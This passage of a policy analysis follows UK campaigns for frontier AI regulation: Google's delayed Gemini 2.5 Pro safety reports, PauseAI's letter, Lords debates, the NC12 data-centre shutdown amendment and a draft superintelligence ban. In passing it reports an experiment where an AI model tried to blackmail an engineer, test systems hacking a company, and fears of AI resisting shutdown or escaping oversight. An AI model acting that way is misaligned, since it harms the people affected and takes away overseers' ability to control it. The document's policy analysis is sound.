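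*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by the policy archive AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs, three of which are relevant here. In paragraph I, companies undertake to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In paragraph VII, they promise to be publicly transparent about these assessments, except where information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. In an introductory passage, they also promise to report models' capabilities and limitations publicly. The companies had to publish a general safety framework by the AI summit in France in early 2025, but the text sets no deadline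 for reports on particular models and does not define deployment.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the time of the announcement, pointed out that paragraph VIII only obliges a company to explain whether it involves outsiders. A company could therefore comply by announcing that nobody outside had tested its model. The analysis found that no company was yet explicitly giving such an explanation.

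At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers made an earlier pledge to open their models to testing before release. Three had yet to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The magazine asked the technology department, DSIT, when it would push for mandatory commitments, and DSIT replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

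### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and said that the model beat rivals on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a report because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, a document describing a model and its testing, when the model went into production. But Harry Booth pointed out in TIME that Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi's comments.

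Well before the letter appeared, the press reported the accusation that Google had broken its word. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics saw a breach of the Seoul commitments and of a 2023 pledge to the White House. Google told them that it had tested the model internally and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether AISI or its American counterpart had received the model, although it had given AISI earlier versions of Gemini.

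| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google published | What it disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | The model, with no safety report | Nothing |
| 16 April | 22 | An eight-page model card | Nothing |
| 28 April | 34 | A 17-page update, with tests for dangerous abilities | That they existed |
| June | About 90 | A full technical report | Their fields and methods, but no names |
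| 29 August | 157 | A statement to the press | AISI and three named companies |

The first of these documents, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), included a short section on safety. Google said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release, but gave no results. It said the model's main safety limitations were a tendency to refuse harmless requests and a tone that could seem "preachy".

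In later versions, Google disclosed more, including by 9 May that the model's hacking abilities had reached an internal alert threshold. Google sets these thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm, and it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level for any of the dangers it tested. Still, people had been using the model for weeks before Google disclosed that it had reached the alert threshold.

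### From a street protest to Parliament

PauseAI first made its complaint at a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025. It had told supporters to expect more than 100 people, and called the protest its biggest yet. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI explained that its ultimate goal was a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers could ensure that advanced systems would be safe. For the time being, it wanted Google to honour its existing promises.

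The group then put the same three requests into a letter, and its volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign. ControlAI relied on paid staff who explained the subject in person, whereas PauseAI's volunteers wrote as constituents about one company and one model. Their emails cannot account for most of the signatures, because MPs are a minority of the signatories and peers have no constituents.

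PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the group released on 29 August and addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, called on the company to:

1. define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it;
2. publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models;
3. state, for each model it releases, which government agencies and independent third parties are testing it, and exactly when.

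The letter had 60 signatories when the press reported it, and the online version now lists 63. They are 14 MPs, 22 members of the Lords (including two bishops) and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. More than two-fifths cannot vote in the UK Parliament, compared with about a quarter of ControlAI's supporters.

The MPs who signed were four Greens, four members of Plaid Cymru, three from Labour, two Conservatives and an independent. All eight Green and Plaid Cymru MPs are also on ControlAI's list, so the letter added few new names in the Commons. Three Labour MPs were too few to worry the party's whips. The letter had stronger support in the Lords, where signatories included Lord Browne of Ladyton, who also signed ControlAI's statement, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

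On extinction, the signatories took a bolder position than ControlAI's did. The letter attributes to Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio an estimate of at least a 10% chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It then calls extinction and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at any cognitive task) "near-term possibilities requiring immediate, serious action". ControlAI's statement attributes the extinction warning only to other people. It is unclear how many of PauseAI's signatories noticed the difference, because the comments they supplied for publication were about Google's transparency.

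### Google's reply

In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

This could easily be read to mean that AISI had checked the model before its release, but Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its outside testers. It had not answered the question about AISI in April, so the letter, or the press interest around it, seems to have prompted the company to answer. The answer gave the critics a stronger argument than any in the letter, because AISI can do little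 to prevent harm from a model that is already in public use.

### Whether Google broke the commitments

PauseAI made its detailed case in a background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. PauseAI argued that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I by publishing its first report more than three weeks after release and leaving out external testing. It also argued that Google had "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

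The first charge is weak if judged by the wording alone. Paragraph I is about assessing risks, not publishing the results, and Google maintained throughout that it had run its own tests before release. The paragraph also did not oblige Google to give AISI the model early. It mentions evaluations by a company's "home government", which the text defines as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. For Google that is the United States, even though its AI laboratory is in London.

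Google's own documents support the complaint about independent testing. *Gemini 2.5*, the company's technical report of June 2025, describes giving outside groups several weeks with a version of the model dated 6 May, six weeks after the first public release. Google had mentioned external testers in April, so some may have started earlier, but it has not shown that anyone independent tested the model before the public could use it. The words "as appropriate" in the pledge let Google argue that it did not need to wait for outside testers, though few people who heard the promise in 2024 would have expected it to work that way.

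The second charge is stronger, though "explicitly" overstates it. Google disclosed in the June report that it paid its outside testers, let them turn safety filters down or off and had them design their own methods. It described them as civil society and commercial organisations, and did not mention governments. Paragraph VIII does not require a company to name testers, so leaving out the names was not a breach. But governments are the paragraph's first example of external actors, and Google did not explain AISI's part until five months after the release. Whether this delay was a breach depends on when the explanation was due, and the companies never agreed a date.

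The letter also accuses Google of failing to provide the "public transparency" promised in paragraph VII, but does not mention that paragraph's exception for risky or commercially sensitive information. The omission makes the promise look firmer than it was. It probably did not affect the outcome, because Google did not rely on the exception in the statements that Fortune and TIME quoted.

Google's least convincing defence is that the release was experimental. The letter argues that a frontier model "has been deployed in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

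Other companies had done no better. According to TIME, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July 2025, and OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool, the same delay as for Google's first model card. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had chosen Google because it was nearby. That made sense for a British campaign, since ministers often argue that the companies they would need to regulate are abroad.

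### From a disputed pledge to the case for law

The letter does not mention the promised frontier AI bill or ask for any law. Its three requests are all addressed to Google. A parliamentarian who opposed regulation could have signed in the hope that companies would make it unnecessary by keeping their commitments, so it would be a mistake to count the 63 who signed as supporters of the bill.

PauseAI argued in its background document for holding Google accountable partly "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation", and had given the same reason before the June protest in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Miller told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation". Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, had told Nolan and Kahn in April that if developers kept falling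 short of their own promises, lawmakers would have to write and enforce transparency requirements that companies could not shirk.

This argument is stronger if it starts from the fact that nobody could settle whether Google had complied, rather than from the claim that Google broke its word, which Google can dispute. The companies had left the timing open, qualified the duty to use outside evaluators and appointed no one to judge compliance. A law could define deployment, set a date for the report and give a regulator the power to demand it. The letter asked Google to do something close to the first two voluntarily. However, a company might rush its tests to meet a fixed date.

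A minister who preferred voluntary agreements could point to what Google did next. In November 2025, the same month it released Gemini 3 Pro, it published a separate safety report on the model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with AISI and publicly named the same three testing companies. By 2026 it was among the developers that had agreed to give the institute access to models before deployment, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because Google had already announced in its first model card, before the protest and the letter, that it would publish regular reports on dangerous capabilities.

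Google remains free to end these arrangements, and foreign law may explain some of the improvement across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind and four other developers had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" and that some lacked genuinely independent audits. If the deadlines prompted the companies to publish more, that is evidence that binding rules work, but a British minister could also argue that other governments' rules are already producing the disclosures campaigners want.

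### Sarah Olney's case against DSIT

Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, a week after the letter appeared. Sarah Olney, the Liberal Democrat MP for Richmond Park, used the change to press for the bill in her PoliticsHome article *The stakes are too high* (2025). She had not signed the letter to Google DeepMind, and her article was about the government's broken promises rather than a company's.

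Olney accused DSIT under Kyle of failing to introduce the bill in Labour's manifesto, hold the consultation that Kyle had said more than a year earlier would begin "shortly", or answer written questions properly. When she asked for the date of a consultation on frontier AI, the department replied with a general statement about supporting regulators.

Olney quoted Lord Vallance, the science minister, as saying that summer that the government remained committed to legislation. She could have made the charge stronger by also mentioning his written answer in July, which was weaker.

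Unlike the letter's signatories, Olney specified what the law should do. She wanted ministers to put AISI on a statutory footing and give it the regulatory powers to deal with risks from the most advanced systems. She wrote that "everyone involved" knew this was needed. That was too sweeping, since ministers had not settled on any such plan, but Kyle's earlier promise to legally require frontier developers to release their safety data supported part of her claim.

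## Debates in the Lords and the amendment on emergency shutdown

The House of Lords held two short debates on superintelligence in January 2026. A Conservative peer opened one and a Labour peer the other, and both thanked ControlAI for its help. Ministers talked at length about the risks but gave no date for a bill. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. MPs never voted on it, but the minister who answered had to explain what emergency powers the government would have, which no minister had done in the Lords.

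### Lord Fairfax's debate on 8 January

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". In his question, he quoted Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who had warned that future AI systems might evade human control. Peers debated the question for just under an hour in Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber and does not vote. Fairfax said ControlAI had helped him prepare his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard.

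He wanted ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international agreement to ban it. These requests go well beyond the manifesto promise, which he did not mention. He thought there might be only five years left to act, and argued that people could not simply shut down a system more intelligent than they are, because it would not let them.

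Twelve peers spoke before the minister, including six Conservatives and only one Labour backbencher. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that the government had promised binding rules and then stalled, so companies had to prepare for rules they had not seen. He was as concerned about business confidence as about safety. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservative front bench, wanted an internationally agreed definition of human-level AI, and said national rules alone would not work because the hardware, data and skills are spread across the world.

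Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, looked for places where governments could intervene. A small number of machines make the most advanced chips, which companies install in huge data centres, some of them in Britain. He asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Ten weeks later, Sobel put a version of that idea into an amendment.

Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour backbencher, said she understood from ControlAI's briefings that nobody had a technical method of controlling superintelligence. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland who sits without a party, and Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, reminded the government of its manifesto. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, asked for binding legislation instead of advisory powers.

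Some peers doubted that superintelligence was the main danger. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, said a growing number of experts thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence without a physical body. She worried more about dependence on AI when the power fails, and described a blackout in Berlin that week which had cut off 45,000 households. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, agreed that AI might escape control, but expected the cause to be systems "in which no one is responsible" rather than machines that suddenly became clever. She said Britain was buying technology from American companies that it could neither inspect nor stop using, and asked for more power for AISI. Her argument supports the promised bill better than one based on superintelligence, because a power to inspect models would be useful even if no one ever builds superintelligence.

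Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, proposed an inquiry like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology from 1982 to 1984. Warnock recommended that research on embryos stop at 14 days, although scientists at the time could keep embryos alive for only about two days. Harding took this as proof that a country can settle moral limits before the technology reaches them. The comparison has a weakness, since Parliament could bind researchers in British laboratories but most leading AI developers are abroad.

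Replying for the government, the whip Lord Leong said that some experts expected human-level AI by 2030, but that existing regulators should oversee most AI "at the point of use". Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this left developers of general AI unregulated. The question was awkward because Labour had promised its bill to cover those developers. Leong answered that the government was still deciding at what level to regulate.

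When Kidron pressed him again, he called regulation "vital" but said he personally thought a single AI bill covering everything would be "very difficult". Labour had promised something much narrower, so his objection was not a reason for delay.

### Lord Hunt's call for a moratorium

On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Such a moratorium is close to ControlAI's main aim, and Hunt began by thanking the group for its support, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

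Hunt argued that AI companies were racing because each feared the others would get there first. He also argued that no country, including the United States and China, would gain from losing control of its military systems. To those who thought a treaty unrealistic, he pointed out that governments had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War and later to ban chemical ones. He cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt wanted ministers to take Hassabis at his word, though a company risks little by making a promise conditional on all its competitors.

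The ten peers who spoke before the minister split evenly over a moratorium or prohibition. Hunt, Foster, the Bishop of Hereford and both Liberal Democrats were in favour. Both Conservatives, both crossbenchers and the other Labour peer either opposed one or thought it would not work.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but unachievable while Donald Trump was president. In the meantime, she wanted companies to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, hoped the minister would confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. He was more worried that Ofcom, the online safety regulator, already had too much to do. Lord Patel, a crossbencher, feared that a halt would delay medical research and preferred regulation that let innovation continue.

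Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher who works on AI, opposed a moratorium. He had discussed it with colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce it. He placed general-purpose AI at the lowest of five levels on a scale published by Google DeepMind, with superintelligence at the top, and expected the next generation of models to reach the second. He therefore asked for a consultation on whether to put AISI on a statutory footing and legally require companies to open their models for safety testing. This was the closest proposal in the two debates to the promised bill.

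Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, argued that a state or terrorist group could build superintelligence far more easily and secretly than a nuclear weapon. He feared that Western countries would restrict themselves while North Korea or al-Qaeda kept developing it. Hunt had asked for an international agreement rather than a one-sided pause, but any agreement becomes one-sided if some parties cheat undetected, so the disagreement is largely about whether cheating can be detected. Goldsmith's point about scarce chips and vast data centres suggests that governments could notice a large project, at least while the most capable models need so much hardware.

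Supporters of the moratorium sometimes overstated their case. Clement-Jones said every country had signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within two years, but the last countries did not ratify it until 2009. He also said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed the campaign's proposals, including a ban on superintelligence and a licensing system. Those parliamentarians had signed only the group's short statement, which contains neither proposal.

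Foster said that a second debate within a month showed growing concern. It also showed how well ControlAI had organised, since she and the peers who opened the two debates had all thanked the group. Several peers across the debates used the same material, such as an experiment in which an AI model tried to blackmail an engineer and an admission by the head of Anthropic that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. They had probably read similar briefings. That does not make their facts wrong, but the twenty peers who took part did not all reach their judgements independently.

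Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the technology minister, replied by describing the work of existing regulators and AISI, then argued that Britain would be safest if it became a global leader in developing and using AI. She never used the word "moratorium". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported her reply as the government's way of dismissing the proposal. Success in AI might give Britain more influence over other countries, but it would not stop a company elsewhere from building a system that nobody could control. Lloyd said only that she could not speculate about new laws before any announcement.

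### Whether ministers' wording moved

At question time on 26 January, three days before his debate, Hunt asked about plans to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. According to Hansard, Lloyd replied that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it. Clement-Jones read out the manifesto promise and pointed out that 18 months had passed without even a consultation. Lloyd said the government would keep peers informed "should and when" it brought one forward.

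On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour signatory of ControlAI's statement, asked when the government would regulate. She wanted independent tests of AI before and after release, and said that leading companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges. PauseAI had made the same complaint about Google. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative who co-founded an association of AI businesses, dissented, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. He said most experts expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and praised the government's light approach. Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbencher, asked whether Britain might copy a Californian law that requires developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong agreed that the government "must do more", but then talked about investment and skills.

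| Date | Occasion | Minister's words on legislation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Lords debate | "we will establish legislation" |
| 8 January 2026 | Fairfax's debate | One bill for everything would be "very difficult" |
| 26 January 2026 | Hunt's question | "We do not speculate on legislation" |
| 29 January 2026 | Hunt's debate | "unable to speculate on any further legislation" |
| 3 February 2026 | Berger's question | "We will legislate where necessary" |
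| 16 July 2026 | Question on AI legislation | "we will legislate where we need to" |

The last two answers repeated an earlier position, although they may look like a concession after the refusals to speculate. On 26 January Lloyd had also said that the government would act where it needed to, and gave the Online Safety Act as an example, as the minister did in July. The government's position had changed earlier, when ministers replaced a promise to legislate with a promise to legislate if necessary, leaving themselves to decide what was necessary.

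In July the minister opened with a separate bill, on "regulation for growth", which she said would help the country seize the opportunities of AI, according to Hansard. She did not mention a consultation on frontier AI. One peer asked whether the government would follow Australia in adopting mandatory standards. Another argued that regulating sector by sector would leave gaps in accountability, and that a single AI bill would give investors and citizens more clarity. The minister said the government would always look for gaps in the law and act "if we need to".

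Ministers were more willing to discuss the danger than legislation to address it. In a written answer of December 2025, published by Hansard, Lloyd said that the possible development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". In February Leong told peers that AI might exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on national security. But he did not take up Fairfax's request to recognise a threat of extinction, and neither he nor Lloyd used the word "extinction" in the January debates.

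### Debates among MPs

MPs had already discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber, on 10 December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent, opened the debate, which Parallel Parliament (2025) republished. According to Westminster Brief, which also republishes debates, one speaker warned that Parliament might never get AI back under control if it did not regulate at the right time. The speaker also discussed the electricity used by data centres, a present harm that ControlAI's statement leaves out.

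By May 2026 the Backbench Business Committee, which schedules debates requested by backbenchers, had approved another debate in Westminster Hall on the risks from advanced AI, lgonza reported. On 20 May an MP raised existential risk at question time in the Commons. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered that the government was building expertise in AISI, encouraging an industry that checks AI systems, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Leong had given the Lords almost the same answer in January.

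Sobel, who by then had a specific proposal before the House, raised the subject again on 2 June in a Westminster Hall debate on national emergencies. He named two kinds of emergency that require long-term planning: climate and nature, and AI and data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

### What new clause 12 would have done

On 18 March 2026 Sobel tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the cybersecurity rules for organisations that provide essential services and extends them to large data centres. lgonza says Sobel drafted the clause with ControlAI's input, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's work with him.

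Eleven MPs added their names to the amendment, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Seven were Labour, two were Conservative, and the others were Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and Iqbal Mohamed. Lake, John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne had also signed ControlAI's statement, but most of the more than 40 MPs who had signed it by May did not sponsor the amendment.

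The full text appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Before declaring an "AI security or operational emergency", the secretary of state would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. an important computer network covered by the bill had suffered a security or operational compromise;
2. an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously;
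3. the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning that it was reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Under these conditions, ministers could have declared an emergency even without superintelligence, for example if criminals used an ordinary AI model to disable hospitals across the country.

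The secretary of state could then have ordered the AI system or the whole data centre to be shut down. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would have been an offence, and ministers could have had premises closed and systems switched off.

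Sobel also included checks on the minister, who would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. He told MPs that any operator ordered to shut down could go straight to the High Court. His draft, however, gave operators that right when ministers used their enforcement powers, without clearly extending it to an operator that obeyed the first order.

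If Parliament had passed NC12, ministers would still have needed to make regulations under clause 29 of the bill to create the shutdown power. The wording was that they "may" do so, so a government that disliked the power could have accepted NC12 and never made the regulations. Narayan had described clause 29 in committee as the "key pillar" of the bill's future-proofing, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026), because it lets the secretary of state update or replace the cyber security rules.

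Every six months, ministers would have had to publish a report on the causes of AI emergencies. The report would have had to cover hostile uses of AI, cyberattacks by autonomous systems, and the development of AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI defines superintelligence in almost the same words.

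In NC12, the phrase "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'" only describes one subject of the required report, and the shutdown power does not depend on it. ControlAI overstates this by saying that NC12 "defines superintelligence" and could have put the first such definition into law. But the report might have been more useful to campaigners than the shutdown power, because ministers would have had to set out their views on superintelligence twice a year, and campaigners could have compared each version with the last.

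The shutdown power had large gaps as a defence against superintelligence. An AI system counted as "used or deployed" only if it was available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. This definition would probably have excluded experimental models that companies had not released, although campaigners fear that companies could lose control of such models. Ministers could have shut down only data centres in the UK. Fairfax's warning that a superintelligent system would not let anyone switch it off also applies to ministers.

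NC12 was better suited to attacks that people carry out with AI, and to systems that cannot resist being switched off. Even in those cases, a shutdown could do damage, since hospitals, banks and public services may depend on the same data centre. Sobel limited the power to catastrophes partly for that reason.

### Narayan's answer in the Commons

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June, together with more than twenty other proposed changes to the bill (Hansard, 2026). Sobel focused on cyberattacks. He cited the 2024 attack on Synnovis, an NHS supplier, which disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. He also cited Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released publicly because its hacking abilities were so strong. He mentioned superintelligence only once, though he had told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm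 as a nuclear strike.

Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, said more about superintelligence. She said humans had always been the most intelligent beings on the planet and had to be able to switch off systems that might surpass them, but "currently we cannot". She wanted the minister to explain how the government would obtain such powers if it rejected NC12. Luke Myer, also Labour, supported last-resort powers over data centres. The Conservative and Liberal Democrat spokespeople concentrated on other amendments.

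Sobel said in his speech that he would not push NC12 to a vote and asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill, so the Commons neither accepted nor rejected it. MPs voted on three other proposals that day, and the government defeated all of them. The closest vote was 162 to 246, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Narayan did not accept NC12 because, he said, the bill already gave ministers enough power. The secretary of state could give orders to regulated organisations if an actual or threatened compromise of their systems put national security at risk. Such an order could require an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model". Narayan called these powers a backstop and encouraged Sobel and Ward to work with the government on other ways to reduce the risk.

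Narayan's answer dealt with only part of the proposal. If one hospital trust isolates a model, everyone else can keep using it. An order to a data centre might achieve more, since the bill regulates the larger ones, but he did not say that ministers could close one down, or that operators would have to install shutdown equipment or practise using it. In a fast-moving emergency, ministers' power to give orders may be of little use if the operator has never prepared to carry them out.

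### What Sobel gained from the amendment

Ministers in the Lords could answer a question about superintelligence by listing investments, but Sobel had proposed an amendment, so Narayan had to explain why the bill did not need it. He described a power over AI models that ministers had not mentioned in the January debates. Campaigners can now ask the government when it would use that power and whether it has tested it. Narayan's statement may also have some legal weight, because since Pepper v Hart (1992) courts can consult a minister's clear explanation of a bill if the resulting Act is ambiguous.

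Sobel had to fit his proposal into a bill about cyber security, so he had to describe an AI catastrophe as a failure of computer networks. He also could not use it to require safety tests before a model's release, which is closer to what Labour had promised. Accepting NC12 in full would not have fulfilled the manifesto promise.

He also gave up the chance of a vote, which is the strongest thing an amendment offers. He would almost certainly have lost, and a heavy defeat might have made the campaign look weak. But a vote would have shown how many of ControlAI's signatories, particularly the Labour ones, would defy the government to support a binding measure.

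The cyber bill went to the Lords on 17 June, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Sobel later introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported. In the Lords, Kidron and Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the cyber bill's definition of a digital service to find out whether the rules would cover generative AI models, according to their explanatory note, published by UK Parliament. Narayan had told MPs that ministers could give orders to regulated organisations. If AI developers are not among them, ministers could order a hospital or a data centre to stop using a dangerous model but could not use the same power against its developer.

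## The bill to ban superintelligence and the letter to Andy Burnham

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had proposed the shutdown amendment NC12, introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Under the bill, anyone who built a superintelligent system in the UK, or recklessly risked building one, could go to prison for life, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the bill, which the government had already refused to do.

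### Sobel's case for a ban

Sobel announced the bill in July in an article for The House, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, soon after OpenAI admitted that AI systems it was testing had hacked another company. He still wanted ministers to have the power to shut down data centres, and he encouraged the Lords to take up his amendment in the autumn. But he thought this power would be of limited use against a system more capable than the engineers and security services trying to contain it.

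He argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, nobody will control it. It would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, so no government would gain by building it first. A government that expects its own engineers to learn to control the system may not accept this argument, and it has a reason to continue, particularly when it fears a rival.

Sobel quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientific officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. ControlAI's draft is stricter because it has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting the ban if researchers solve the problem of control. Parliament would have to change the law again to end the ban.

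In the same article, Sobel admitted that his bill might not bring about an international agreement on its own, but wrote that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". A backbencher's bill can at most press ministers to state a position, since only an Act could compel them to do anything.

When he introduced the bill, Sobel told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons. "We need to take back control," he said, using the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Browne had also appealed to sovereignty, which he thought requires humanity to stay in control of AI. He pointed out that AISI's voluntary tests cannot protect the country if somebody builds superintelligence, in Britain or abroad. A British ban would not stop a developer abroad either, so both men wanted it to lead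 to an international one.

### ControlAI's draft and the bill before Parliament

ControlAI published its draft on 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with supporting the drafting. On the page with its statement, ControlAI also says it presented a full draft bill to the prime minister's office, and calls for a "surgical AI Bill".

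Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, and UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion as "Artificial superintelligence". ControlAI's draft is titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, but the published wording is otherwise almost the same. Both would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of artificial superintelligence systems.

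Parallel Parliament explains that an MP can introduce a bill with only a title and a summary, so there may be no full parliamentary text to compare with ControlAI's draft. Pinsent Masons treated the draft as the content of Sobel's bill. The draft is therefore the best guide to what the bill would do, though Sobel could still change it before a second reading.

### Superintelligence as power over the state

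Clause 3 of the draft defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

With this definition, a court would not have to decide how intelligent a machine is. A technology minister told the Lords in January that people disagreed about how to define superintelligence, and ControlAI's definition partly answers that objection. An American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar still includes intelligence in its definition. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sanders' office, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if it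 could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A machine that equalled human scientists but posed no threat to the state would be banned under the American bill but not the British one.

ControlAI does not make clear whether the British definition requires a system to be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. If one is enough, a program that helped a criminal gang avoid the police might qualify, provided the damage to security was serious. The definition also does not require the system to act alone, so it could cover a powerful hacking tool under human direction.

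A breach would be even harder to prove, because nobody can safely test whether a machine could overpower the army, and a prosecution after it had done so would come too late. ControlAI's draft would therefore regulate "precursors", the things a developer would need, or would be likely to produce, on the way to superintelligence.

### Computing power, dangerous skills and automated research

A precursor resource is a measurable input essential to developing superintelligence. Ministers would have to list computing power as one, which the draft defines as the capacity of chips and systems built mainly for AI work. A precursor skill is an ability that suggests an AI system is getting closer to superintelligence. A precursor accelerant is a research goal that, if achieved, would make superintelligence much more likely.

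| Precursor | What ministers must list | Main rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing power for AI | Large suppliers record who uses it and for what | Civil penalty with no stated maximum |
| Skill | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology such as weapons | Developers take precautions against improving it | Fine that ministers set later |
| Accelerant | Automated AI research | Nobody may intentionally engage in it | Up to life in prison, or for companies a fine of up to 10% of turnover |

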